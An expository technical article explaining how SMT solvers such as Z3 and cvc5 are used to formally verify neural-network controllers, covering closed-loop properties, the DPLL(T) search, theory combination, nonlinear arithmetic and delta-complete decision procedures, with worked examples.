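# SMT solvers such as Z3 as verification tools for learned controllers

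## Learned controllers and the properties one wants proved

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that decides whether a logical formula about numbers and other data has a solution. Z3, from Microsoft Research, is among the best known. Programmers have long used SMT solvers to find bugs in software and hardware, and researchers now also apply them to learned controllers, such as a neural network that flies a drone. They write the controller, the physical system it steers and a type of failure as one formula. Any solution the solver finds describes a concrete failure. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the failure cannot happen, at least in the system as the engineers modeled it.

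A controller is a rule that takes the current state of a system, called the plant, and returns an action that changes it. The state is a list of numbers, such as position and speed, and the action is another list, such as the thrust of each motor. A learned controller, or policy, is a function, usually a neural network, that results from training rather than being written by hand.

Reinforcement learning is a common way to produce such a function. A program lets the network act, mostly in simulation, scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and adjusts the network so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026), in *MonoRace*, used it to train a racing drone's controller, which has three layers of 64 artificial neurons and turns an estimate of the drone's state into motor commands 500 times a second. Guido de Croon, one of the team, spoke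 of "millions of tries" in Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *LeLaR*, trained a satellite's attitude controller entirely in simulation and then ran it in orbit. Once a second, the controller maps 39 numbers to the torques of three reaction wheels. The team added a "Safety Cage", a monitor that switches the network off when the telemetry leaves preset limits.

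Imitation learning trains a network to copy an expert, a controller that already works but takes too much computation to run. In *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots*, Hsiao, Tagliabue and colleagues (2025) used a model predictive controller as the expert for a 750-milligram robot. This kind of controller plans ahead by repeatedly solving an optimisation problem during flight. They trained a two-layer network on pairs of states and expert actions, then refined it with a few further demonstrations from the expert. The network needs only a few microseconds per action. Guarantees that hold for the expert do not automatically hold for the network, because the two agree only approximately, and mainly near the states in the training data. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* that optimising a reward,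 as reinforcement learning does, gives no formal guarantee about the resulting controller either.

### ReLU networks and the closed loop

In a feedforward network, numbers pass through a sequence of layers in one direction. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation, to the result. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write layer i as

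z_i = σ_i(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i), with z_0 = x,

where W_i holds the weights, b_i the constants and σ_i is the activation. In a ReLU network the activation of the hidden layers is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(0, v). A neuron with a positive input passes it on and counts as active; otherwise it outputs zero and counts as inactive. The output layer of a controller often has no activation, so that actions can be negative. Since ReLU is linear on each side of zero, the whole network is piecewise linear, a surface of flat pieces that meet along creases. That is less restrictive than it may seem. Networks of this kind can approximate any continuous function, a theorem that Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*. Three of the six networks that Bahnam and colleagues used in competition had ReLU activations, including the most reliable one. The other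 three had tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve.

A network on its own is only a function. Safety comes into question once its output changes the plant and the plant's new state becomes its next input. Let x be the state now, x' the state one time step later, π the controller and f the plant. Then

x' = f(x, π(x)),

and this combination of controller and plant is the closed loop. Physical plants change continuously, so a formula in terms of steps is often an approximation. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the record of a yearly comparison of verification tools, obtain discrete-time versions of their test problems by adding to the state its current rate of change times the length of the step. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, also allow a bounded disturbance, which gives each state a whole set of possible successors.

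A plant with a single state variable is enough to show how a loop can go wrong. Let x ≥ 0 and

x' = 1.5x + u,

where u is the action. With u = 0 the state grows by half at every step. The controller is a ReLU network with two hidden neurons:

u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

Up to x = 1 only the first neuron has any effect, and u = −x. Above 1 both are active, their slopes cancel, and u stays at −1 however large x becomes. The two-neuron controller therefore pushes back in proportion to the state until it reaches its limit, much as a motor with limited torque would. Substituting u into the plant gives the closed loop:

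x' = 0.5x for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and x' = 1.5x − 1 for x > 1.

The graph of the next state x' against the present state x leaves the origin with slope 0.5, bends at (1, 0.5), and continues with slope 1.5. It meets the diagonal x' = x at 0 and 2, the two fixed points, where the loop leaves the state unchanged. Between them the graph lies below the diagonal, so the state shrinks at every step. Beyond 2 it lies above the diagonal, so the state grows. A run from 1.9 goes through 1.85, 1.78, 1.66, 1.49, 1.24, 0.86 and 0.43, and then halves at every step. A run from 2.1 goes through 2.15, 2.23, 2.34, 2.51, 2.76 and 3.14, and grows without bound. At x = 2 the controller's push of 1 exactly cancels the plant's growth, and above 2 the growth exceeds this push, which is already the controller's maximum.

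### Four kinds of property

Nobody can fully specify what it means to fly or drive well. Albarghouthi makes the same point about recognising a cat in a picture, and concludes that verification should target particular desirable properties, which people can state exactly. For controllers, it helps to separate four kinds of property.

A one-decision property, also called an input-output property, concerns the network alone at a single moment. Liu and colleagues give it the form "if x ∈ X, then π(x) ∈ Y", where X is a set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. In aviation, for example, a collision-avoidance network should turn the aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left. For the two-neuron controller, one might require that −1 ≤ u ≤ 0 whenever 0 ≤ x ≤ 10. The serious limitation of such a property is that it leaves out the plant. Every action of the two-neuron controller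 respects those bounds, yet the state still diverges when it starts at 2.1. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug-delivery system, also notes that tools that check a network in isolation cannot establish that the closed loop stays safe over time.

Safety over time means that no run from an allowed start ever enters an unsafe set. In one problem that Sasaki and colleagues use, the car ahead brakes suddenly, and for the next five seconds the gap must be at least 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds. Kresse and colleagues distinguish safety up to a finite horizon, such as these five seconds, from safety for all time, which they establish by showing that from some step on the loop can reach only states already accounted for. They also explain that looking one step ahead is not enough, because a car can be travelling too fast to brake in time while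 it is still well short of the obstacle. Similarly, if the unsafe set of the two-neuron loop is x > 3, the state 2.1 is outside it, but six steps later the state is 3.14.

The opposite requirement is that the system reach a goal by a deadline. Akinwande and colleagues express this as a formula: for every initial state there is a time t, no later than T, at which the state lies in the goal set. In a test problem from Sasaki and colleagues, a simple model of a car must come almost to rest near the origin within ten seconds. For the two-neuron loop, one could require that the state reach 0.5 or less within seven steps from every start between 0 and 1.9. No single deadline works for all starts below 2. A start at 1.999999, for example, needs 35 steps just to get down to 1.

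A fixed point is asymptotically stable if runs that start close enough to it stay close and converge to it. In the two-neuron loop, 0 is asymptotically stable but 2 is not, because any deviation from 2 grows by half at each step. The region of attraction of 0, the set of starting states that converge to it, is 0 ≤ x < 2. Convergence has no deadline, and so no last step at which to check it, so control engineers usually prove it indirectly with a Lyapunov function. This is an energy-like quantity that is zero at the fixed point, positive elsewhere and smaller after every step, as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*.

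### What testing leaves open

Developers normally test a controller by running it many times. The most reliable racing network of Bahnam and colleagues succeeded in 38 of 43 real flights (88.4 percent), and they attribute most of the mishaps to development or hardware. They also ran each network 100 times in simulation while varying the physical parameters by 30 percent, and about 90 percent of the runs succeeded. Such tests estimate how often a controller fails in similar conditions, but they are weak evidence that it never fails. A controller with a true failure rate of 3 percent would still complete 100 runs without a failure about one time in twenty. Real conditions may also differ from the test conditions. The team found simulated crash rates less predictive than simulated lap times because the simulator did not accurately model errors in the drone's vision-based estimate of its state.

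More samples would narrow the estimate but could not prove the property, since, as Liu and colleagues note, the inputs are effectively infinite in number. If a tester of the two-neuron loop draws 1,000 starts at random between 0 and 2.001, only starts above 2 diverge, and the chance that no sample lands there is about 61 percent. Even if one lands at 2.0001, the state is only 2.006 after ten steps, and a tester who stops at that point sees nothing wrong. After thirty steps it is about 21. Run length therefore matters for properties of the loop, in addition to the gaps between samples that are the only concern for a one-decision property.

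One failing test run is enough to refute a property, but the failure needs checking because simulators make numerical errors. The developers of CORA, one of the tools Sasaki and colleagues compared, first look for violations with random simulations, then confirm any they find with a method that accounts for those errors.

### From "all states" to "some state"

An SMT solver looks for a solution to a formula, whereas each property above is a claim about all states. A property P holds for every allowed state exactly when no allowed state violates it, so the engineer gives the solver the negation, "some allowed state violates P".

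Here, a formula is an expression built from variables, arithmetic, comparisons and the connectives "and", "or" and "not". It becomes true or false once every variable has a value. A formula is satisfiable if at least one choice of values makes it true, and valid if every choice does. The method works because a formula is valid precisely when its negation is unsatisfiable, a rule stated in *Propositional Logic*, a page of Microsoft's guide to Z3.

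The table gives queries for the two-neuron loop. The variables x₀, x₁ and so on are the states at successive steps, and each query that uses them also contains the closed-loop equation linking each state to the next. The one-decision query contains the controller's equation for u.

| Kind of property | Claim about all states | Query about some state |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | if 0 ≤ x ≤ 10, then −1 ≤ u ≤ 0 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 10, and u < −1 or u > 0 |
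| Safety for ten steps | if 0 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1.5, the state never exceeds 1.5 | 0 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1.5, and x₁ > 1.5 or x₂ > 1.5 or … or x₁₀ > 1.5 |
| Reaching a goal in seven steps | if 0 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1.9, some state is at most 0.5 | 0 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1.9, and x₀ > 0.5 and x₁ > 0.5 and … and x₇ > 0.5 |
| Stability of 0, through a Lyapunov function V | if 0 < x < 2, then V(x') < V(x) | 0 < x < 2, and V(x') ≥ V(x) |

The safety query joins the steps with "or" because a single bad step violates safety, while the goal query joins them with "and" because the controller misses the goal only if it misses it at every step. The stability query checks only that V decreases, and someone must first supply V.

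The solver returns sat if the query has a solution and unsat if it has none. After sat, Z3 can print the values that make the formula true. For a verification query, those values are a counterexample, meaning a state or a whole run in which the property fails. Unsat proves the property for the model, because it means that no counterexample exists among the allowed states, including the infinitely many that no test would have tried. Z3 may also return unknown when it cannot decide, according to Microsoft's *Basic Commands*.

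A verification method is sound if its "verified" verdicts are never wrong, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Definitions differ on false alarms. Liu and colleagues treat them as a failure of completeness, while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a sound method to produce only genuine counterexamples. Many fast methods are incomplete because they compute a set somewhat larger than the states the loop can really reach. If this larger set touches the unsafe region, they cannot tell whether the loop can reach that region. A controller that fails such a check may therefore still be safe, as Kresse and colleagues stress. For sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the system can reach an unsafe state.

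## How an SMT solver decides a formula

Each query for the two-neuron loop combines inequalities between numbers, which algebra can settle, with connectives such as "or", which multiply the number of cases. An SMT solver has a separate component for each. The connectives go to the SAT engine, a program for propositional logic, where every variable is either true or false. The theory solver handles the inequalities and receives only constraints joined by "and". A theory fixes the meaning of a set of symbols. In linear real arithmetic, for example, + and ≤ have their usual meaning over the real numbers, and a formula may multiply a variable by a constant but not by another variable. "Modulo theories" means that a solution must be consistent with these meanings.

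Most SMT solvers split a formula into cases only as they need them. In principle, one could expand the formula into all its cases and check each with a theory solver, but Barrett and Tinelli (2018), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, reject this as impractical because the number of cases often grows exponentially. Thirty independent two-way "or"s give more than a billion cases. The usual procedure for generating cases as needed is called DPLL(T) or CDCL(T), where T stands for the theory. DPLL is named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, and CDCL stands for the "conflict-driven clause learning" of modern SAT engines.

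### One query, step by step

Take the formula

(x ≤ 1 or x ≥ 3) and u = −1 and 1.5x + u > 3 and x ≤ 2.5.

Here 1.5x + u is the next state of the plant from the previous section, and −1 is its controller's strongest push. A solution would be a state of at most 2.5 from which the next state is above 3 despite the full push. The part in brackets excludes the states between 1 and 3, mainly to give the solver a choice to make.

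The solver first replaces each comparison, or atom, by a Boolean variable: A for x ≤ 1, B for x ≥ 3, C for u = −1, D for 1.5x + u > 3 and E for x ≤ 2.5. This leaves

(A or B) and C and D and E.

SAT engines work on formulas made of clauses joined by "and". A clause is one literal or several joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation.

The engine begins with Boolean propagation, also known as unit propagation, which makes the last literal of a clause true when all the others are false. C, D and E are clauses with a single literal, so they become true at once. The clause "A or B" leaves a choice, so the engine makes a decision, say A. Every clause is now true, so the formula is satisfied at the propositional level. The theory solver, however, receives x ≤ 1, u = −1, 1.5x + u > 3 and x ≤ 2.5, and finds that they have no common solution, because 1.5x + u is at most 0.5 when x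 ≤ 1 and u = −1.

The theory solver returns a contradictory subset of the constraints, here A, C and D, and the solver adds the conflict clause "not A or not C or not D" to the formula. This clause holds for all numbers x and u, so it removes no solutions, but it rules out the assignment that just failed. The SAT engine starts again. C and D now force A to be false, "A or B" forces B to be true, and the theory solver rejects x ≥ 3 together with x ≤ 2.5. The solver then adds the clause "not B or not E". Propagation alone now leads to a contradiction, and with no decision left to revise, the solver returns unsat.

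Each branch contradicts one bound, but the query has a shorter refutation. With u = −1 and x ≤ 2.5, the next state is at most 2.75, so C, D and E contradict one another regardless of the choice between A and B. The theory solver could have returned this conflict the first time, but was not required to. An incremental theory solver, which checks constraints as the engine adds them instead of waiting until every clause is true, would have found the contradiction before the engine made any decision.

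### Learning and backjumping

If the last bound is 2.8 instead of 2.5, the shortcut disappears, because from x = 2.8 the next state is 3.2. Suppose the query also contains a choice that has nothing to do with x, "y ≤ 0 or y ≥ 5", where y is some other state variable. One possible run with an incremental theory solver looks like this:

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propagation | u = −1, 1.5x + u > 3 and x ≤ 2.8 are true; x = 2.7 would satisfy all three |
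| 2 | Decision | y ≤ 0 |
| 3 | Decision | x ≤ 1, which contradicts u = −1 and 1.5x + u > 3 |
| 4 | Learning | new clause: x > 1 or u ≠ −1 or 1.5x + u ≤ 3 |
| 5 | Backjump | the engine withdraws both decisions and adds x > 1 |
| 6 | Propagation | x ≥ 3, from the clause "x ≤ 1 or x ≥ 3" |
| 7 | Theory check | x ≥ 3 contradicts x ≤ 2.8; no decision remains, so unsat |

The backjump in step 5 withdraws y ≤ 0 as well as the latest decision. The learned clause involves two constraints that were true before any decision, so x > 1 must hold whatever y is. Plain backtracking would withdraw only the latest decision, fail on x ≥ 3, and then repeat the whole argument about x with y ≥ 5. With ten irrelevant choices of this kind, it could repeat the argument 1,024 times.

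Conflicts often come at the end of a long chain of propagations. The engine then works backwards through the clauses responsible and learns a clause about a common cause. Small clauses are best. *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories* (Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli, 2006) points out that the solver could learn the negation of the entire assignment, but that this clause might have thousands of literals and would exclude little beyond the assignment that just failed.

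A theory solver can also deduce consequences of the current assignment before a conflict arises, which is called theory propagation. In the example, x ≤ 2.8 implies that x ≥ 3 is false. This forces x ≤ 1, which contradicts the other constraints, so the solver finds the conflict without making any decisions. For difference logic, where every constraint bounds the difference of two variables, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found that exhaustive theory propagation usually made their solver faster by several orders of magnitude. In other theories, finding every consequence can take more time than it saves. As a compromise, cvc5's theory solvers may run a quick check while the assignment is partial and must run a full check once it is complete, as Barbosa, Barrett and colleagues describe in *cvc5*.

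Nieuwenhuis and colleagues prove that this search ends. Each backjump adds a literal at an earlier decision level than the one where the conflict arose, and a formula has only finitely many literals, so this cannot go on forever. Solvers also discard old clauses and occasionally restart with an empty assignment, but the search still ends if the restarts become rarer. The proof assumes that the theory solver can decide any set of constraints joined by "and". Solvers for linear arithmetic can, usually with a version of the simplex method.

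### Splitting on demand

Some constraints require a choice between alternatives. The constraint u ≠ −1 means that either u < −1 or u > −1. Similarly, if a controller chooses a gear g and the arithmetic solver, treating g as a real number, finds g = 2.5, then either g ≤ 2 or g ≥ 3, because g must be a whole number. In *splitting on demand*, the theory solver passes such alternatives to the SAT engine as a new clause, such as "g ≤ 2 or g ≥ 3", and the engine treats them like any other choice. The theory solver therefore does not need its own procedures for decisions and backtracking.

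The new clause may contain atoms that the original formula did not, so the search could run forever if the theory solver kept introducing new ones. *Splitting on Demand in SAT Modulo Theories*, by Barrett, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, shows that the procedure terminates if all new literals come from a finite set that depends only on the input. A gear between 1 and 5 satisfies this condition because it allows only a few different splits.

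### Combining theories

A ReLU network and a linear plant need only linear real arithmetic. Other queries mix theories, for example when control software reads values from an array, or when the engineer leaves part of the system unspecified. Suppose f is a controller about which the formula says nothing except that equal observations produce equal actions. Logicians call such an f an uninterpreted function. A short example from Barrett and colleagues then reads

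a = b and f(a) − c ≤ 3 and f(b) − c ≥ 4.

The theory of equality handles f and arithmetic handles subtraction, but neither handles both. The method of Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen first separates the two by naming the shared values, c₁ = f(a) and c₂ = f(b). The equality solver receives a = b and these two definitions, while the arithmetic solver receives c₁ − c ≤ 3 and c₂ − c ≥ 4. Each set is satisfiable on its own, but the equality solver can derive c₁ = c₂ from a = b and pass this equation to the arithmetic solver. Then c₁ − c must be both at most 3 and at least 4, so the query is unsat.

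In general, the solvers must agree on an arrangement, meaning which shared variables are equal and which differ. Four shared variables allow 15 arrangements and ten allow 115,975, so solvers try them all only as a last resort. In linear arithmetic over the reals, it is enough for the solvers to pass on single equations. This is not always enough for integers. For example, 1 ≤ n ≤ 2 implies that n is 1 or 2 but does not determine which, so the solver has to split into cases.

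According to Barrett and Tinelli, the method requires that the theories share no symbols except equality, and that every formula satisfiable in one of them also be satisfiable when infinitely many values are available. Numbers of a fixed bit width violate the second condition, since eight bits allow only 256 values. A solver that ignores this condition does not produce a false unsat, but it may fail to detect that a formula has no solution. Newer combination methods, including the one in cvc5, relax the condition.

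### Why quantifiers are harder

The queries so far contain only free variables, for which the solver has to find one suitable value each. Negating the property achieves this for a claim about all states, but not for a claim that contains both "some" and "all". Consider the plant x' = 1.5x + u with the controller u = −kx, and the question of whether there is a gain k such that

for every x from 0 to 1, 0 ≤ (1.5 − k)x ≤ 0.5.

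The solver has to find one k that works for every x, and there are infinitely many x. Negating the claim gives "for every k there is an x that fails", which is no easier.

SMT solvers usually replace "for every x" by selected instances. With x = 0.1, the condition only requires k to lie between −3.5 and 1.5, which allows k = 0. But x = 1 is a counterexample to k = 0, and adding that instance narrows k to between 1 and 1.5. The solver can then try k = 1 and check that no x violates the condition. This works well in linear arithmetic, and cvc5 has a specialised procedure of this kind. If the selected instances contradict one another, the original formula is unsat. Otherwise, the solver has proved nothing until it can rule out a contradiction from the remaining instances.

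For real arithmetic there are also methods that eliminate quantifiers, but Barrett and Tinelli describe them as computationally heavy and note that they normally fail when the formula also contains uninterpreted functions. In full first-order logic no algorithm can decide every formula, so a solver may return unknown or run indefinitely. It is therefore better to keep quantifiers out of queries about a controller where possible. For example, the goal-reaching property in the previous section contains "there is a time", but since it covers only seven steps, it can be expressed with "or" instead.

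### Models, unsat cores and proofs

When a solver answers sat, the values it returns are called a model. Without the bound x ≤ 2.5, the traced query has the model x = 3 and u = −1, which gives a next state of 3.5. An engineer can run such values in a simulator to reproduce the failure.

When the answer is unsat, there are no values to inspect, but many solvers can return an unsat core, a subset of the assertions that is already contradictory. For the query with the bound 2.5, a core could consist of u = −1, 1.5x + u > 3 and x ≤ 2.5. This core omits the restriction to x ≤ 1 or x ≥ 3, so the result also holds for the states in between. Cores also help engineers find mistakes. If the core for a closed-loop query contains no part of the controller, the property would hold for any controller, and the most likely explanation is that the engineer wrote contradictory assumptions about the plant or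 the starting states. However, a solver need not return the smallest possible core.

Some solvers can also write out a proof, a list of inference steps that a separate program can check. Barbosa and colleagues designed cvc5 so that producing a proof should add at most a linear overhead to the solving time, and checking it should be easier than finding it. cvc5 can write its proofs in three formats, including one for the proof assistant Lean 4.

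### The solvers and their common language

Nelson and Oppen published their combination method in 1979 as a tool for program verification. SAT engines improved greatly from the late 1990s, and by 2006 they could decide industrial problems with tens of thousands of variables and millions of clauses, according to Nieuwenhuis and colleagues. Their DPLL(T) solver, Barcelogic, won all four divisions it entered at the 2005 SMT competition. Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner of Microsoft Research presented Z3 in 2008, and Microsoft made it open source in 2015.

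Z3 changes quickly. The release list in the Z3 Theorem Prover Project's *an efficient SMT solver library* (2026) dates version 5.0.0 to 17 July 2026 and version 5.4.1 to 11 November, with six releases in the last four weeks of that period. Z3's *RELEASE NOTES* for 5.0.0 include faster nonlinear arithmetic, which matters for plants whose models contain products of variables, and a parallel search in which threads share some of the facts they derive. They also list fixes for soundness errors, for instance in handling strings and recursive functions, so anyone who publishes a verification result should state the exact version.

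cvc5, from Stanford, the University of Iowa and other institutions, appeared in 2022 as the successor to CVC4. It supports all standard theories and some others, including real arithmetic with functions such as sine, which appear in the equations of many mechanical plants. Yices 2, from SRI International, and MathSAT 5, from the Fondazione Bruno Kessler and the University of Trento, are further general-purpose solvers.

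All four read SMT-LIB, a common input language, so an engineer can give the same query to several solvers and compare the verdicts. Silvio Ranise and Cesare Tinelli started the SMT-LIB initiative in 2002, according to SMT-LIB's *Credits*. In this language, the traced query is:

```
(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const x Real)
(declare-const u Real)
(assert (or (<= x 1.0) (>= x 3.0)))
(assert (= u (- 1.0)))
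(assert (> (+ (* 1.5 x) u) 3.0))
(assert (<= x 2.5))
(check-sat)
```

QF_LRA stands for quantifier-free linear real arithmetic, and operators come before their arguments, so (<= x 2.5) means x ≤ 2.5. The script declares x and u as constants, although most people would call them variables. The tutorial *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025) explains that logicians usually reserve "variable" for symbols under a quantifier. The current version of the SMT-LIB language is 2.7. Tinelli wrote in March 2026, in a reply to Kristoffer's *Question about the current state of SMT-LIB 3* (2026), that the more expressive version 3 had no official reference document yet.

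### SAT, integer programming and interactive proof

A SAT solver on its own can handle numbers if they are encoded bit by bit. Early SMT tools translated whole formulas this way, and solvers still do so for machine integers. But the translation loses the structure of arithmetic, so even x + y = y + x can be hard to prove. A fixed number of bits also cannot represent all real numbers.

Integer programming is a closer relative. It looks for the best value of a linear objective subject to linear constraints, where some variables must be whole numbers. Every "or" has to become arithmetic. If x lies between 0 and 10, one can express "x ≤ 1 or x ≥ 3" with a variable b that is 0 or 1:

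x ≤ 1 + 9b and x ≥ 3b.

An integer programming solver first lets the binary variable b take any value between 0 and 1, which admits false solutions such as x = 2 with b = 0.5, and then branches on b to remove them. This relaxation can rule out many cases at once, and integer programming is the natural choice for finding the worst violation rather than just any violation. However, it requires bounds on x, and most integer programming solvers compute with rounded numbers and tolerate slight violations of the constraints. SMT solvers normally do linear arithmetic with exact fractions and can combine it with other theories. The two approaches overlap, since the SMT solver cvc5 borrows branching and cutting planes from integer programming.

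In interactive theorem proving, a person develops the proof in a system such as Lean, which checks every step. This takes much more human work than SMT solving but allows far more general statements, such as a stability theorem for a whole class of plants. Blaster combines the two approaches by simplifying a Lean theorem as far as it can and sending what is left to Z3. For a learned controller, a person can prove once that certain inequalities imply stability, and an SMT solver can then check those inequalities for the thousands of weights in a particular network.

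## The logical theories and what each can say about a controller

Whether a solver can answer a query depends mostly on the arithmetic in it. If the plant's equations contain only sums and constant multiples, any general-purpose SMT solver can in principle answer the query, but a single cosine can remove that guarantee. A theory is decidable if some algorithm answers every query in it correctly in finite time. Choosing a theory therefore means weighing what it can express against whether it is decidable and how fast the required computation grows.

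### Linear real arithmetic

Linear real arithmetic can express ReLU networks, linear plants, limits on states and actions, and plants that switch between linear modes, such as a heater that is either on or off.

The theory solver normally uses a version of the simplex method, which keeps a current value for every variable and repairs violated bounds one at a time. For example, the query in the previous section includes the constraints u = −1, 1.5x + u > 3 and x ≤ 2.5. The solver defines s = 1.5x + u, so that each constraint becomes a bound on one variable. It might start from x = 0 and u = −1, which gives s = −1. That is too low, so it raises s to its bound of 3 by increasing x to about 2.67, which violates x ≤ 2.5. To lower x, the solver would have to lower s or raise u, but s is at its lower bound and u is at its upper bound, so the three constraints cannot all hold.

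Algorithms can decide constraints joined by "and" in polynomial time. Queries about ReLU networks are NP-complete because each ReLU neuron adds an "or".

Linear arithmetic does not allow products of two variables, so it cannot exactly represent drag that grows with the square of speed, or the control law u = −kx when the gain k is also a variable. Even for a linear plant, a Lyapunov function such as V = x² takes the query out of linear arithmetic.

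### Polynomial arithmetic

Nonlinear real arithmetic also allows products of variables, and therefore polynomials. It can express fractions and roots indirectly if we rewrite w = x/(1 + x²) as w(1 + x²) = x, and w = √x as w² = x with w ≥ 0. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to propose controllers together with functions meant to prove them safe. In one example, each action has the form −x/(1 + x²), where x is a state variable, and cvc5 proved that the actions always stay between −1 and 1.

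Alfred Tarski showed that this theory is decidable, but his procedure was far too slow to use. George Collins later developed cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), which divides the space of all variable values into finitely many cells in which no polynomial of the formula changes sign. Testing one point per cell therefore settles the formula. To find the cells, the algorithm derives polynomials with one fewer variable, whose zeros mark where the arrangement of cells changes, and repeats this until one variable is left. In the worst case, the number of steps is doubly exponential in the number of variables. If it were 2 to the power 2ⁿ, for example, it would be 256 for three variables, 65,536 for four and about 4.3 billion for five.

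Z3 uses a procedure called NLSAT, which Jovanović and de Moura, in *Solving Non-Linear Arithmetic*, designed to avoid constructing all these cells in advance. It assigns values to the real variables one after another and works out a cell only when an assignment fails. Suppose a plant starts inside the disc x² + y² < 1, the next value of one state variable is the product xy, and values above 1 are unsafe. The query is

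x² + y² < 1 and xy > 1.

NLSAT might first try x = 0.5. The first constraint then requires y to lie between about −0.87 and 0.87, and the second requires y > 2, so no y satisfies both. Excluding only x = 0.5 would leave infinitely many values to try, so NLSAT finds the points where the conflict could change as x varies. These are x = 1 and x = −1, where the disc ends, and x = 0, where y drops out of the second constraint. The curves x² + y² = 1 and xy = 1 would add more points if they met, but that would require x⁴ − x² + 1 = 0, which has no real solution. None of the three points lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the same conflict holds throughout that interval, and the solver learns a clause that excludes all of it. If it next tries x = 2, no y satisfies the first constraint, and the solver excludes every x above 1. After at most seven conflicts no value of x is left, and the answer is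 unsat.

Jovanović and de Moura save work by deriving new polynomials only from the few constraints that conflict, whereas CAD starts from all of them. They also prove that the search ends, provided the learned constraints come from a finite set. The worst case is still bad, so the number of variables matters a great deal.

cvc5 starts with a cheaper method, which Kremer, Reynolds and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperating Techniques for Solving Nonlinear Real Arithmetic in the cvc5 SMT Solver*, describe. It first treats each product as an unrelated variable. For xy > 0, x > 1 and y < 0, the linear solver may then propose x = 2, y = −1 and xy = 1. cvc5 rules this out by adding a fact about multiplication, namely that a positive number times a negative one is negative. If such facts do not settle the query, it turns to an algebraic method closely related to CAD.

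Kremer and colleagues compared the solvers on 11,552 benchmarks with a limit of 20 minutes each. cvc5 solved 10,733, Yices 2 solved 10,416 and Z3 solved 10,343. The method that uses only facts about multiplication proved more queries unsat than the algebraic method alone (5,376 against 5,077), but found far fewer solutions (3,421 against 5,001). Its higher unsat count is encouraging for verification, where unsat is the desired answer. But the benchmarks were a general collection rather than a set of controllers, and Z3 has since changed its nonlinear solver, so the ranking is only a weak guide to how the solvers now compare on controllers.

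### Sine, exponential and tanh

The equations for pendulums, steered cars and tilting drones contain sines and cosines. Adding sine to real arithmetic makes it undecidable, because a formula can then define the whole numbers. It can define π as the number between 3 and 4 whose sine is zero, and sin(πn) = 0 holds exactly when n is a whole number. Formulas with sine can therefore express every polynomial equation in whole numbers, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no algorithm can decide, for every such equation, whether it has a solution.

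The exponential function on its own is a different case. Tarski asked in the 1950s whether real arithmetic remains decidable when one adds it, and the question was still open when Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, connected it with neural networks. The sigmoid and tanh activations are built from exponentials, since

tanh(v) = (eᵛ − e⁻ᵛ)/(eᵛ + e⁻ᵛ).

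An algorithm for Tarski's problem could therefore verify networks that use them. Isac and colleagues also proved the converse, that an algorithm able to verify every network built from ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU would solve Tarski's problem. They knew of no method guaranteed to finish with a correct answer for networks with smooth activations, such as the racing drone's tanh networks. *Verisig* (2018) shows that, under mild assumptions, verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

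Undecidability means that no algorithm can decide every formula, but many queries with sines are easy. If the variables are bounded, a small change to the question makes all such queries decidable.

### Answers up to a tolerance

The change is to let the solver be wrong by a small amount, in one direction only. Let δ (delta) be a small positive number. The δ-weakening of a formula loosens every constraint by δ, so that f = 0 becomes |f| ≤ δ. For inequalities, *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) replaces t ≥ 0 by t ≥ −δ and t > 0 by t > −δ. Every solution of the original formula also satisfies the weakened one, but the reverse need not hold. A δ-complete solver returns one of two answers:

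- unsat: the original formula has no solution.
- delta-sat: the weakened formula has a solution.

When a query has no solution but its weakened version does, the solver may return either unsat or delta-sat. For example, the query x² ≤ −0.001 has no solution because squares are never negative. With δ = 0.01, the weakened query is x² ≤ 0.009, which holds at x = 0, so the solver may return delta-sat. With δ = 0.0001, the weakened query is x² ≤ −0.0009, which still has no solution, so unsat is the only correct answer.

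Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, proved that a δ-complete procedure exists for every positive rational δ if each variable ranges over a bounded interval and the functions are computable, meaning that a program can approximate their values to any desired precision. Polynomials, sine, the exponential function and the solutions of most ordinary differential equations used in engineering are computable.

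The proof is short enough to follow for a single equation f(x) = 0. A computable function on a bounded region cannot change arbitrarily fast, so one can calculate a distance ε such that f changes by less than δ/4 between points closer together than ε. The procedure lays a grid over the region so that every point is within ε of a grid point, and computes f at each grid point with an error below δ/8. There are two cases:

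1. At some grid point the computed value is below δ/2 in size. The true value is then below 5δ/8, so this point satisfies the weakened equation and the answer is delta-sat.
2. At every grid point the computed value is at least δ/2 in size. The true values are then at least 3δ/8. Any other point is close to a grid point, so f is at least 3δ/8 − δ/4 = δ/8 in size there too. It is never zero, and the answer is unsat.

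For formulas with several constraints, the procedure makes the same comparison for each constraint and then evaluates the "and"s and "or"s.

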